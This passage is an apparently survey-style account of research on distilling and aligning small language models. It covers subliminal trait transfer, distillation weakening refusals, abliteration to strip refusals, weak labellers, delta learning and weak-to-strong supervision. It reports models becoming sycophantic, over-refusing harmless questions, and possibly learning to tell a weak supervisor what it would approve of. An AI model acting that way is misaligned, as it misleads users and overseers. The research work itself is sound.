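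Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with similar frequency, and these still produced 40–92% of the effect in one family of models, though only 5–36% in another. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal in larger models.

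On-policy distillation passes traits between different models more readily. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears, then had them score text that students had written, after screening out any mention of the animal. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than the transfer through number lists. A teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where the student's text doesn't use it, so filtering only the text doesn't remove the signal. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the effect.

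Unexpectedly, the 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. If that holds more widely, a small student of a much larger teacher is less likely to pick up its teacher's traits than the specialist models of 2026, whose teachers are often further-trained copies of the student. But the experiments cover only harmless preferences, and results may differ for data richer than numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry a trait between architectures, and found that once a trait reaches the first student in a chain, it fades only slowly as each student teaches the next. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, so testing for one trait may miss others.

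### Refusals after training on harmless data

Whether distillation makes a student safer depends partly on what the student could do beforehand. The students in Gudibande and colleagues' study were pretrained models that had not been trained to refuse requests, and imitating ChatGPT made them less toxic because they learned to decline as it did. Many students are now assistants already trained to refuse harmful requests, and distillation could weaken that behavior.

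Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured the loss. They trained three small assistants on about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers, together with token probabilities from a larger model in the same family. Some students saw the text in the usual chat format, with special markers around each turn, and others saw it without the markers. As a control, the researchers also trained students on the reference answers without a teacher. The figures show how often each student complied with harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test:

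| Student | Before training | Teacher, no markers | Teacher, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Training on harmless data in the chat format weakened refusals in all three students. Qwen's refusals weakened about as much without a teacher, so the teacher can't be the cause. On another safety test, Gemma's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with a teacher and to 53.2% without one. Only Llama did clearly worse with a teacher than without one on both tests.

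In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, Llama and Gemma lost very little of their ability to refuse when only the student or only the teacher saw the markers. This suggests that showing the markers to both models matters more than the format of the student's training text, which the researchers blame. Leaving the markers out for both models also limited the damage in most cases, but the students then improved less at following instructions.

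### Copying refusals directly

Training on a safe teacher's refusals seems an obvious remedy, but it can backfire. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected OpenAI o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three assistants to imitate the replies, then tested them on a separate set of harmful prompts, to which o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time:

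| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After all o1-mini's replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma and Qwen became less safe after training on all of o1-mini's replies, while Llama's small drop in safety was within the normal variation between runs. About a third of the replies were careful, partly helpful answers near the line between safe and unsafe. A student can learn from these to engage with a dangerous topic without learning where the teacher would stop. Removing them left Llama and Qwen safer than before training, though Gemma was still less safe. All three students also lost between 5 and 8 points on school arithmetic, and the simpler refusals didn't prevent that.

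### Students that learn only to reason

Kini and colleagues studied models trained for reasoning with little attention to safety. Those that learned from a stronger reasoning model resisted 20% of harmful requests, compared with 80% for ordinary assistants. Yet they also refused 32% of harmless questions about right and wrong, while the assistants refused 0.5%. They gave stereotyped answers to neutral prompts 10.5% of the time, up from 4.9%, and toxicity rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.3%.

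The closest measure of honesty was how often a model declined questions about events after its training data ended. The distilled models declined 8% of them and the ordinary assistants 25%, so the distilled models more often answered questions whose answers they could not have known. But after seeing examples of refusals, the distilled models protected privacy better than the assistants did, revealing personal details from a prompt 5% of the time, compared with 22%.

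These comparisons overstate how much reasoning data damages a model's safety behaviour. One of the distilled models, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, started from a pretrained mathematics model, not from the assistant that Kini and colleagues compared it with. Some of the difference therefore comes from safety training that the student never had. Either way, the user gets a model that is good at mathematics and poor at judging what to refuse.

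A specialist student can also end up less safe than both its teacher and its starting model. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a student trained to imitate a medical model's answers. After training, the student gave unsafe replies to 43 of 50 harmful prompts, up from 23 before training, while the teacher gave 33. This fits AI companies' claims that unauthorised copies of their models lack safeguards, although this teacher had few safeguards itself.

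### Teacher size, data and method

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students who learned to reason about safety from larger or more capable teachers weren't reliably safer, though smaller teachers did more damage to the students' general usefulness. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger students, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, unsafe answers still rose, by 0.9 points for Qwen, 6.8 for Gemma and 8.4 for Llama.

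The choice of data has a clearer effect. In the o1-mini experiment, changing only which replies the students learned from turned a loss of safety into a gain for two of the three. Selecting data this way is harder for reasoning models. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a teacher's reasoning often wavers over a harmful request, or includes dangerous details, before it reaches a refusal. Discarding every example with such a flaw would have left only 6.6% of the data, so it was more practical to prompt the teacher to avoid the flaws.

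The experiment with tool-using models showed that filtering the data isn't enough if the teacher is unsafe. The animal experiments suggest that this risk is greatest when the teacher and student share an origin. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled students focus on whether the student has kept the teacher's skills and don't check what happened to its safety behaviour, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

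The training method may help with problems that selection can't fix. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining, and a student of the same size that hadn't. Both were then trained further on school mathematics to test whether they would keep refusing harmful requests. The student kept more of its resistance after on-policy distillation than after imitating the teacher's text, which sometimes left it less robust than ordinary safety training did. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so heavily that it refused nearly every request, including harmless ones. It then applied on-policy distillation selectively, and its students learned to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

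## Aligning a small model without a large teacher

A student can pick up a teacher's style, biases and unsafe habits along with its skills, so a developer might prefer to do without a large teacher. Researchers have tried having a small model criticise its own answers, training a very small labeller on a limited number of human choices, and using pairs of answers from two small models.

### Self-critique in small models

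Constitutional AI is the best-known form of self-critique, but Anthropic's main results came from models with 52 billion parameters. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied the method to Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion.

Zhang first taught the pretrained model to hold a conversation by training it on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with GPT-4's answers. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

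On a set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. The model also became less helpful. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The second-turn score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell only from 6.84 to 6.63. The finished model also sometimes repeated itself, ending an answer with several polite farewells in a row.

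Zhang's experiment doesn't establish the conclusion that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. Zhang traced the repetition to the first stage, in which many of the rewritten answers contained strings of repeated emojis that nobody had removed. A short program could have deleted them, but Zhang did not retrain the model on cleaned data or try the same recipe on a larger model. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model is a poor substitute for that larger model because it had different training data and had already learned to be helpful from human feedback.

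The safety gain is also hard to attribute to self-critique, because GPT-4o gave all the preference labels and Zhang reports no scores for the model between the two stages. Some or most of the gain may have come from GPT-4o's labels.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique, without further training, in four assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' refusals by removing a single direction from their activations, a procedure called abliteration. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

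The two models built on Llama 3.1, Meta's ordinary assistant and a reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, improved most. The reasoning model produced no harmful rewrites in several of the six categories of harm. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little because they often failed to identify harmful answers, and some of their critiques even suggested ways to make those answers more useful. Llama 3.1 more often identified the harm but sometimes only added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

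Abliteration may explain part of the difference between families. Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while Llama 3.1's fell by less than a point. But Qwen2.5 scored between 67% and 88% on multiple-choice questions about safety. It could often identify harm when choosing from a list, so a more specific critique prompt might have helped. Gemma 2 lost only two points on the moral test, so damaged moral judgement is a less convincing explanation for its poor critiques.

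### A small labeller trained on human choices

A small model can also supply preference labels. Google improved a policy with labels from a model of the same size. Later, *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) used a much smaller labeller, OPT-125M, mainly for students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

Tao and Li started with about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which crowd workers had chosen the better answer in each pair. They used half of the pairs to train the labeller, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO on the human choices. The resulting model gave an implied score for any answer. They used those scores to pick a winner in each of the remaining pairs, ignoring the human labels, and trained the student on these new labels in the same two steps. For comparison,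 they trained another copy of the student on the same pairs with the original human labels.

A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model then scored the students' answers to new prompts:

| Student | Labels from OPT-125M | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT 2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT 6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT 13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |

The small labeller produced a better student than human labels did every time, and again when the task was summarising Reddit posts. But the advantage may not be real. Over five other random splits of the data, the smallest student averaged 4.81 with the small labeller and 4.67 with human labels. Tao and Li report variances that correspond to standard deviations of more than 0.3, so the result is closer to a tie. GPT-4's comparison of answers to 100 prompts also showed little difference between the two kinds of student.

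A tie with human labels would still be impressive. It also differs from the result of Burns and colleagues, who found a clear gap between weak and human supervision. But they measured how accurately models predicted preferences, not how well a student wrote.

Larger labellers made little difference. The 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 4.78 with labels from OPT-1.3B, 4.91 with labels from Llama 3 8B, and 4.52, the lowest score, with labels from GPT-4. But GPT-4 worked only from a prompt, while the other models had trained on about 50,000 choices by the same pool of crowd workers. This comparison shows the value of training a labeller for its task, and GPT-4 might have done better if it had been trained on the same choices.

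### Why mediocre labels worked

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs. If the human labels were all correct and OPT-125M's errors were random, the earlier calculation implies that a model would need about 22 times as many OPT-125M labels as human labels to learn the same thing.

Tao and Li tested the effect of random errors by reversing 39.4% of the human labels. The student scored 3.91 when trained on these labels and 4.84 when trained on OPT-125M's, although both sets of labels matched the original human labels equally often.

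The labeller's mistakes were less harmful because they fell mostly on close calls. In 44% of the pairs on which it disagreed with people, the reward model scored the labeller's choice higher. Even a student trained only on these disputed pairs, using the labeller's choices, scored 4.01, up from about 2.2 before training. Agreement rate therefore understates the quality of a labeller whose errors are mostly on difficult pairs.

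The method still depended heavily on human labels. OPT-125M learned what to prefer from them, and the student's score rose as more became available. When people labelled a sixteenth of the dataset, or about 6,000 pairs, the student scored 4.31. When they labelled an eighth, it scored 4.72, and labelling more than that brought only small gains.

### Giving confident labels more weight

If a small labeller is reliable on clear cases, it makes sense to give those cases more influence. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* does this by multiplying the DPO loss for each pair by a weight:

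$$C = 2\,\sigma(r_w-r_l)-1$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the labeller's scores for the winning and losing answers. If the scores differ by 0.2, the pair has a weight of 0.10. If they differ by 2, the weight is 0.76. A pair with equal scores has no influence. The researchers also tried discarding uncertain pairs, but the best cut-off varied between datasets, and weighting worked better than the cut-offs they tried.

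The score was how often a reward model rated the finished student's answer above that of the same student after imitation alone. In one setup, people labelled 30% of the pairs and OPT-125M labelled the rest, with weights on its labels. A 1.3-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 68.8% over four datasets, compared with 66.4% when people labelled every pair. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 0.5-billion-parameter labeller, the figures were 70.6% and 65.1%. The weighted labels did worse than full human labelling in only one of the eight comparisons. In another test, human labels for 20% of the data were enough to match full human labelling, although 20% of Anthropic's dataset is about 34,000 choices.

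Without the weights, small labellers were less dependable than Tao and Li's results suggest. On summarisation, OPT students of four sizes averaged 50.0% with unweighted labels, 58.2% with weighted labels and 55.2% with human labels. But the unweighted labels also came from a worse labeller, trained by Tao and Li's method, which agreed with people on 55% of pairs. The researchers' own labeller, trained to output a score directly, agreed on about 65%. Some of the improvement credited to the weights may therefore come from better labels.

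The human labels had no weights either. People also disagree most on close calls, so a fairer test would give those pairs less weight in both datasets. Each result comes from a single training run, and a reward model did all the judging, so the evidence for beating human labels is weaker than the evidence for nearly matching them with fewer labels.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

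Delta learning needs no labeller, because it always treats the larger model's answer as better. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used a 32-billion-parameter model for the preferred answers, but *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested whether two small models would be enough.

A student can learn more from a comparison between two answers than from either answer alone, as a simple experiment shows. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After it imitated answers with three headings, its average fell to 4.4. But when it trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, because the student began turning almost every word into a heading. It had learned that more headings were better, but not how many to use. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

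The main experiment started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had learned from demonstrations but not preferences. The researchers kept the 271,000 prompts from Tülu 3's preference stage and replaced the answers and GPT-4o's judgements with pairs from small models. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Preferred model's own score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
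| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data and avoided about $10,000 in fees for GPT-4o's judgements. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. The preferred model in this pair was about as good as the student, so it was "weak" only compared with the models it replaced. Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the student, still helped, but by only two points.

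Marking the larger model's answer as better approximated GPT-4o's judgement well. The two methods agreed on 80.5% of the pairs from the best small models. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels for those pairs scored 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 scored by a student trained on the labels based on model size.

A larger quality gap between the two answers helped until the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Pairing two strong models sometimes left the student worse than before, as when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that the student learned to avoid the rejected answers, which were much better than its own.

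### Why the difference can point the right way

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a proof for a simple classifier. A model in this setting is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the correct one, $\theta^*$. Write $\theta_c$ for the better teacher and $\theta_r$ for the worse one, both with length 1. Training the student $\theta_0$ to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, to

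$$\theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c-\theta_r)$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the length of training. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines of their angles to the correct direction are then 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student towards a less accurate model. But the difference between the teachers has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 in the correct direction, so following it can improve the student.

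The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. These do the most damage when they align with the student's own errors, which is unlikely for random errors in a space with thousands of dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student. The errors still accumulate, so training too long can undo the gain.

Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, so the proof is only a guide. But Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found a similar effect in mathematical reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, without checking any answers. It improved about as much as when they trained it to prefer correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions to incorrect ones. Training it to imitate the 7-billion-parameter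 model's solutions made it worse.

Whether the final answers were correct mattered little. In a further test, the same student trained on pairs of solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct solutions were preferred to wrong ones, and to 71.9% when both solutions were wrong. Even preferring wrong solutions to correct ones helped slightly. The researchers infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning steps. A large model was still useful outside mathematics, where scores in science and programming rose as the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with better ones, up to 49 billion parameters.

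### When the difference is mostly style

A fixed pair of models also differs in ways that have nothing to do with quality. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a student can learn to prefer bullet points. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how often such a feature would predict the label by itself:

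$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of preferred and rejected answers with the feature. In the bullet-point example, the result is 75%. Collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't reduce it.

In one set of experiments, training on answers from a single pair of models worked much worse than training on judge-ranked answers from many models. The judged data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved when trained on the judged data, but three of them got worse when trained on pairs from Qwen3's 4- and 0.6-billion-parameter models.

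The larger Qwen3 model wrote the longer answer 82% of the time, but length can't fully explain the poor results, since pairs of OLMo 2 models whose answers were almost equal in length also gave poor results. On school arithmetic, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish one model pair's preferred answers from its rejected ones by formatting alone.

These results conflict with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which data from a single pair of models worked as well as judged data for both Tülu 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student. Curci and colleagues did not test that paper's best pair or either of those students, so the choice of models may explain the disagreement. A developer can't assume that any two models of different sizes will make a useful pair.

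Using more models helps somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. Three of four students did better than with single pairs. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma student, for example, improved by 2.0 points instead of 0.8. All of them remained well behind students trained on the judged data, which suggests that the judge contributed something beyond variety.

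The difference between two models can also include bad behaviour, which helps explain why Olmo 3 became more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% before preference training, 35% after training on only the Qwen3 pairs, and 0.6% when the preferred and rejected answers were swapped. The larger Qwen3 model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

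The researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the training data, and removing the training pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect. But the ratio of the two models' own rates of the behaviour predicted the student's rate well across 15 pairs of models, including some pairs of small models. A developer could therefore test both models for unwanted behaviours before generating any data.

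### What each approach still borrows

Delta learning has become popular for training open models, but a large model usually supplies the preferred answers. Ettinger and colleagues adopted it for Olmo 3 Think partly because ranking answers with a judge requires a varied pool of models, and few open models show their full reasoning. They no longer needed the judge, but they still used Qwen3-32B as a teacher, which is more than four times the size of the 7-billion-parameter student.

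Even the version of delta learning that used two small models started with a student that had already learned from GPT-4o's demonstrations and from people. The small Qwen and Llama models that wrote the pairs were also finished assistants, whose training other companies had already paid for. Delta learning is therefore a cheap way to improve an existing assistant, but it hasn't been shown to create one from a pretrained model.

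Tao and Li came closer to aligning a small model without a large teacher, since their students started as pretrained models and no large model labelled the data. They relied instead on thousands of human choices and a dataset that already contained two answers to every prompt. A developer working in a new language or field would first have to find or generate such pairs of answers.

Self-critique reduces the need for human labels, but people still have to write the principles. Zhang's model also learned conversation from GPT-4 and answer preferences from GPT-4o. The best critic in Chacón Menke and Tan's comparison had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The evidence for replacing a large teacher is therefore strongest for preference labels and much weaker for the demonstrations that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

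## When the supervisor is weaker than the student

Tao and Li used a small labeller mainly to save money. Other researchers study weak supervisors because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run, yet preference training depends on people making judgements like these.

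Researchers at OpenAI studied this problem with the models they had in 2023 by having a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. They hoped the large model would already have most of the necessary ability from pretraining, so the supervisor would only have to draw it out.

### Measuring weak-to-strong generalization

The experiment has three steps:

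1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label the other half, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

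A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if its labels had all been correct. In a small test on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which got 56.6% right. A student built on a much better vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so its PGR was

$$\frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 41.5\%$$

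Another student had a PGR of 57.8% but scored only 60.7%, because its ceiling was lower. PGR compares a student with its own ceiling, so a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model.

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They covered three kinds of task:

| Task | What the student predicted | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning |
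|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, science, reading and so on | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% with some closer in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two answers people preferred | About 10%, and rarely over 20% |

The weakest result is on reward modelling, the task closest to alignment. Burns and colleagues raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points by first fine-tuning the student on the text of the conversations, without preference labels. When they also stopped training at the best point, the PGR reached 30–40%, but they needed the correct labels to find that point. They didn't train a policy with these reward models, so the results don't show how well the models would work when a policy is optimised against them.

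Students almost always outperform their supervisors. This is less impressive if the student could already do the task before fine-tuning. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards every label, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answer into the label. For a yes-or-no question $x$, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes", $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

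$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for matching a probability. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.80, which rounds to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary fine-tuning would have pulled the student down towards 0.30, but now it can keep its answer. The researchers raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels had the most influence at the start.

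On the language tasks, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs an estimate of how often each answer should occur, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

The confidence loss reinforces the student's beliefs whether or not they are correct, so it can also make the student less accurate. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Lang, Huang and Li used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On science questions, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 77.9% to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a reading test, it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below GPT-2's 64.9%.

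Their alternative uses the student's own answer only where a classifier predicts that the student will be right. They trained the classifier on other datasets for which they had correct answers. This method gave 83.3% on the science questions and 68.6% on BoolQ, where the ceilings were 93.4% and 89.9%.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A supervisor's labels reflect both the task and the supervisor's mistakes. If pretraining has already given the student a good internal representation of the task, the student may learn the task more easily than the mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, even though training pushed all of them to copy the labels.

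Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur turned this idea into a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_w$ the supervisor's labels and $f_s$ what the student learns from them, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

$$d(f_s, f^*) \;\le\; d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two, which the researchers call the misfit. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the size of the misfit.

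In a made-up example with two inputs, the true values are 4 and 0, and the supervisor's labels are 3 and 2. The student can learn any value for the first input but always predicts 0 for the second, so the closest it can get to the labels is 3 and 0. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and the student's is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The misfit between the student's predictions and the labels is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit, because the student couldn't reproduce the supervisor's mistake on the second input.

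The proof is geometric. Training takes the student to the point closest to the labels among the functions it can learn, which include the truth. If this set of functions is convex, the lines from the student's point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

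The result rests on four assumptions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels over all inputs, not just a sample.
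- The student can represent the truth exactly.

The supervisor can be any model. A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions. If the student can only get within an error of $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the bound loosens by a term that grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and a limited number of labels adds further terms that shrink as the number of labels grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. It also weakened the convexity assumption by considering mixtures of several strong models, but this adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

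The guaranteed improvement comes from the misfit, which is the part of the labels the student cannot copy. If the student can copy the labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

### The same disagreement under a large teacher

Now suppose the teacher is large and always right, and the true values are 4 and 3. The student still predicts 0 for the second input, so it learns 4 and 0. The misfit is 9/2 = 4.5 and the teacher's error is zero, so the inequality would require the student's error to be at most −4.5, but it is actually 4.5. The guarantee fails because the student can't represent the truth, so its disagreement with a correct teacher is all error. The relaxed theorem still applies, but $\varepsilon$ is so large that its bound is too loose to be useful.

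Model size doesn't appear in the theorem, so a small student could still improve on a large teacher if the task is simple enough for the student to represent and the teacher makes mistakes that the student can't copy. When the two models disagree, a developer can tell which one is wrong only by checking them against correct answers.

A developer with a weak supervisor wants the student to disregard some of the labels, whereas one with a strong teacher usually wants the student to match them more closely. With a strong teacher, the confidence loss would encourage a small student to keep its own mistakes even when the teacher corrects them.

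### Whether a strong student learns the mistakes

The most obvious objection to weak supervision is that a strong enough student will learn to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues accept that this should happen with unlimited data and ordinary fine-tuning, which would bring the PGR to zero. They saw early signs of this in their experiments. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling.

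The finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors is only partly reassuring. The students in those experiments had not been pretrained to predict small models' answers, but future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human judgements. Such a student could learn to give the answer its supervisor would approve of, even when it could give a better one. The language tasks may also have been unusually easy, since similar questions probably appeared in the pretraining text. The AlexNet test avoids this second problem because its students had not been trained on labelled images.

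Later researchers have replied to the objection by removing the bad labels, asking the weak model for something easier than a label, or transferring only what the weak model has learned.

### Filtering the labels

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct. The network's input is the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer, which may contain signs of an error that are missing from the answer's wording and stated confidence. The student then trains only on the labels that the network rates most likely to be correct.

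In one test, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model supervised a 13-billion-parameter one on multiple-choice questions:

| Model or training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student, randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Student, filtered weak labels | 80.9% |
| Student, correct labels | 81.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the filter. These figures also show a weakness of PGR. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 81% before learning anything from the supervisor, and training on the random labels would raise it to only 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's performance, which gives 12% for the random labels and 96% for the filtered ones.

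A 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.1% on chess puzzles when trained on filtered labels from a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, and 39.9% when trained on the same number of correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. Most of the difference came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels on the same puzzles with the dataset's own answers, the student scored 43.6%.

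The filter must be trained on correct labels. For the multiple-choice questions, these came from a different dataset in the same format, and for chess, from other puzzles on the same website. The filter worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. This limits its use for the original problem, in which people can't supply correct labels for the hardest tasks. Training a filter on easier tasks might work if the supervisor's errors look similar on the hard ones.

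### Weak models as critics

A supervisor that can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores a condition. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticises the strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. On-policy distillation then trains the strong model to answer as it would after seeing the criticism, so that it no longer needs the critic.

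A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy at following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. The science result is fragile because 42.7% was the best score among ten checkpoints on 121 questions, and the last checkpoint scored 39.3%.

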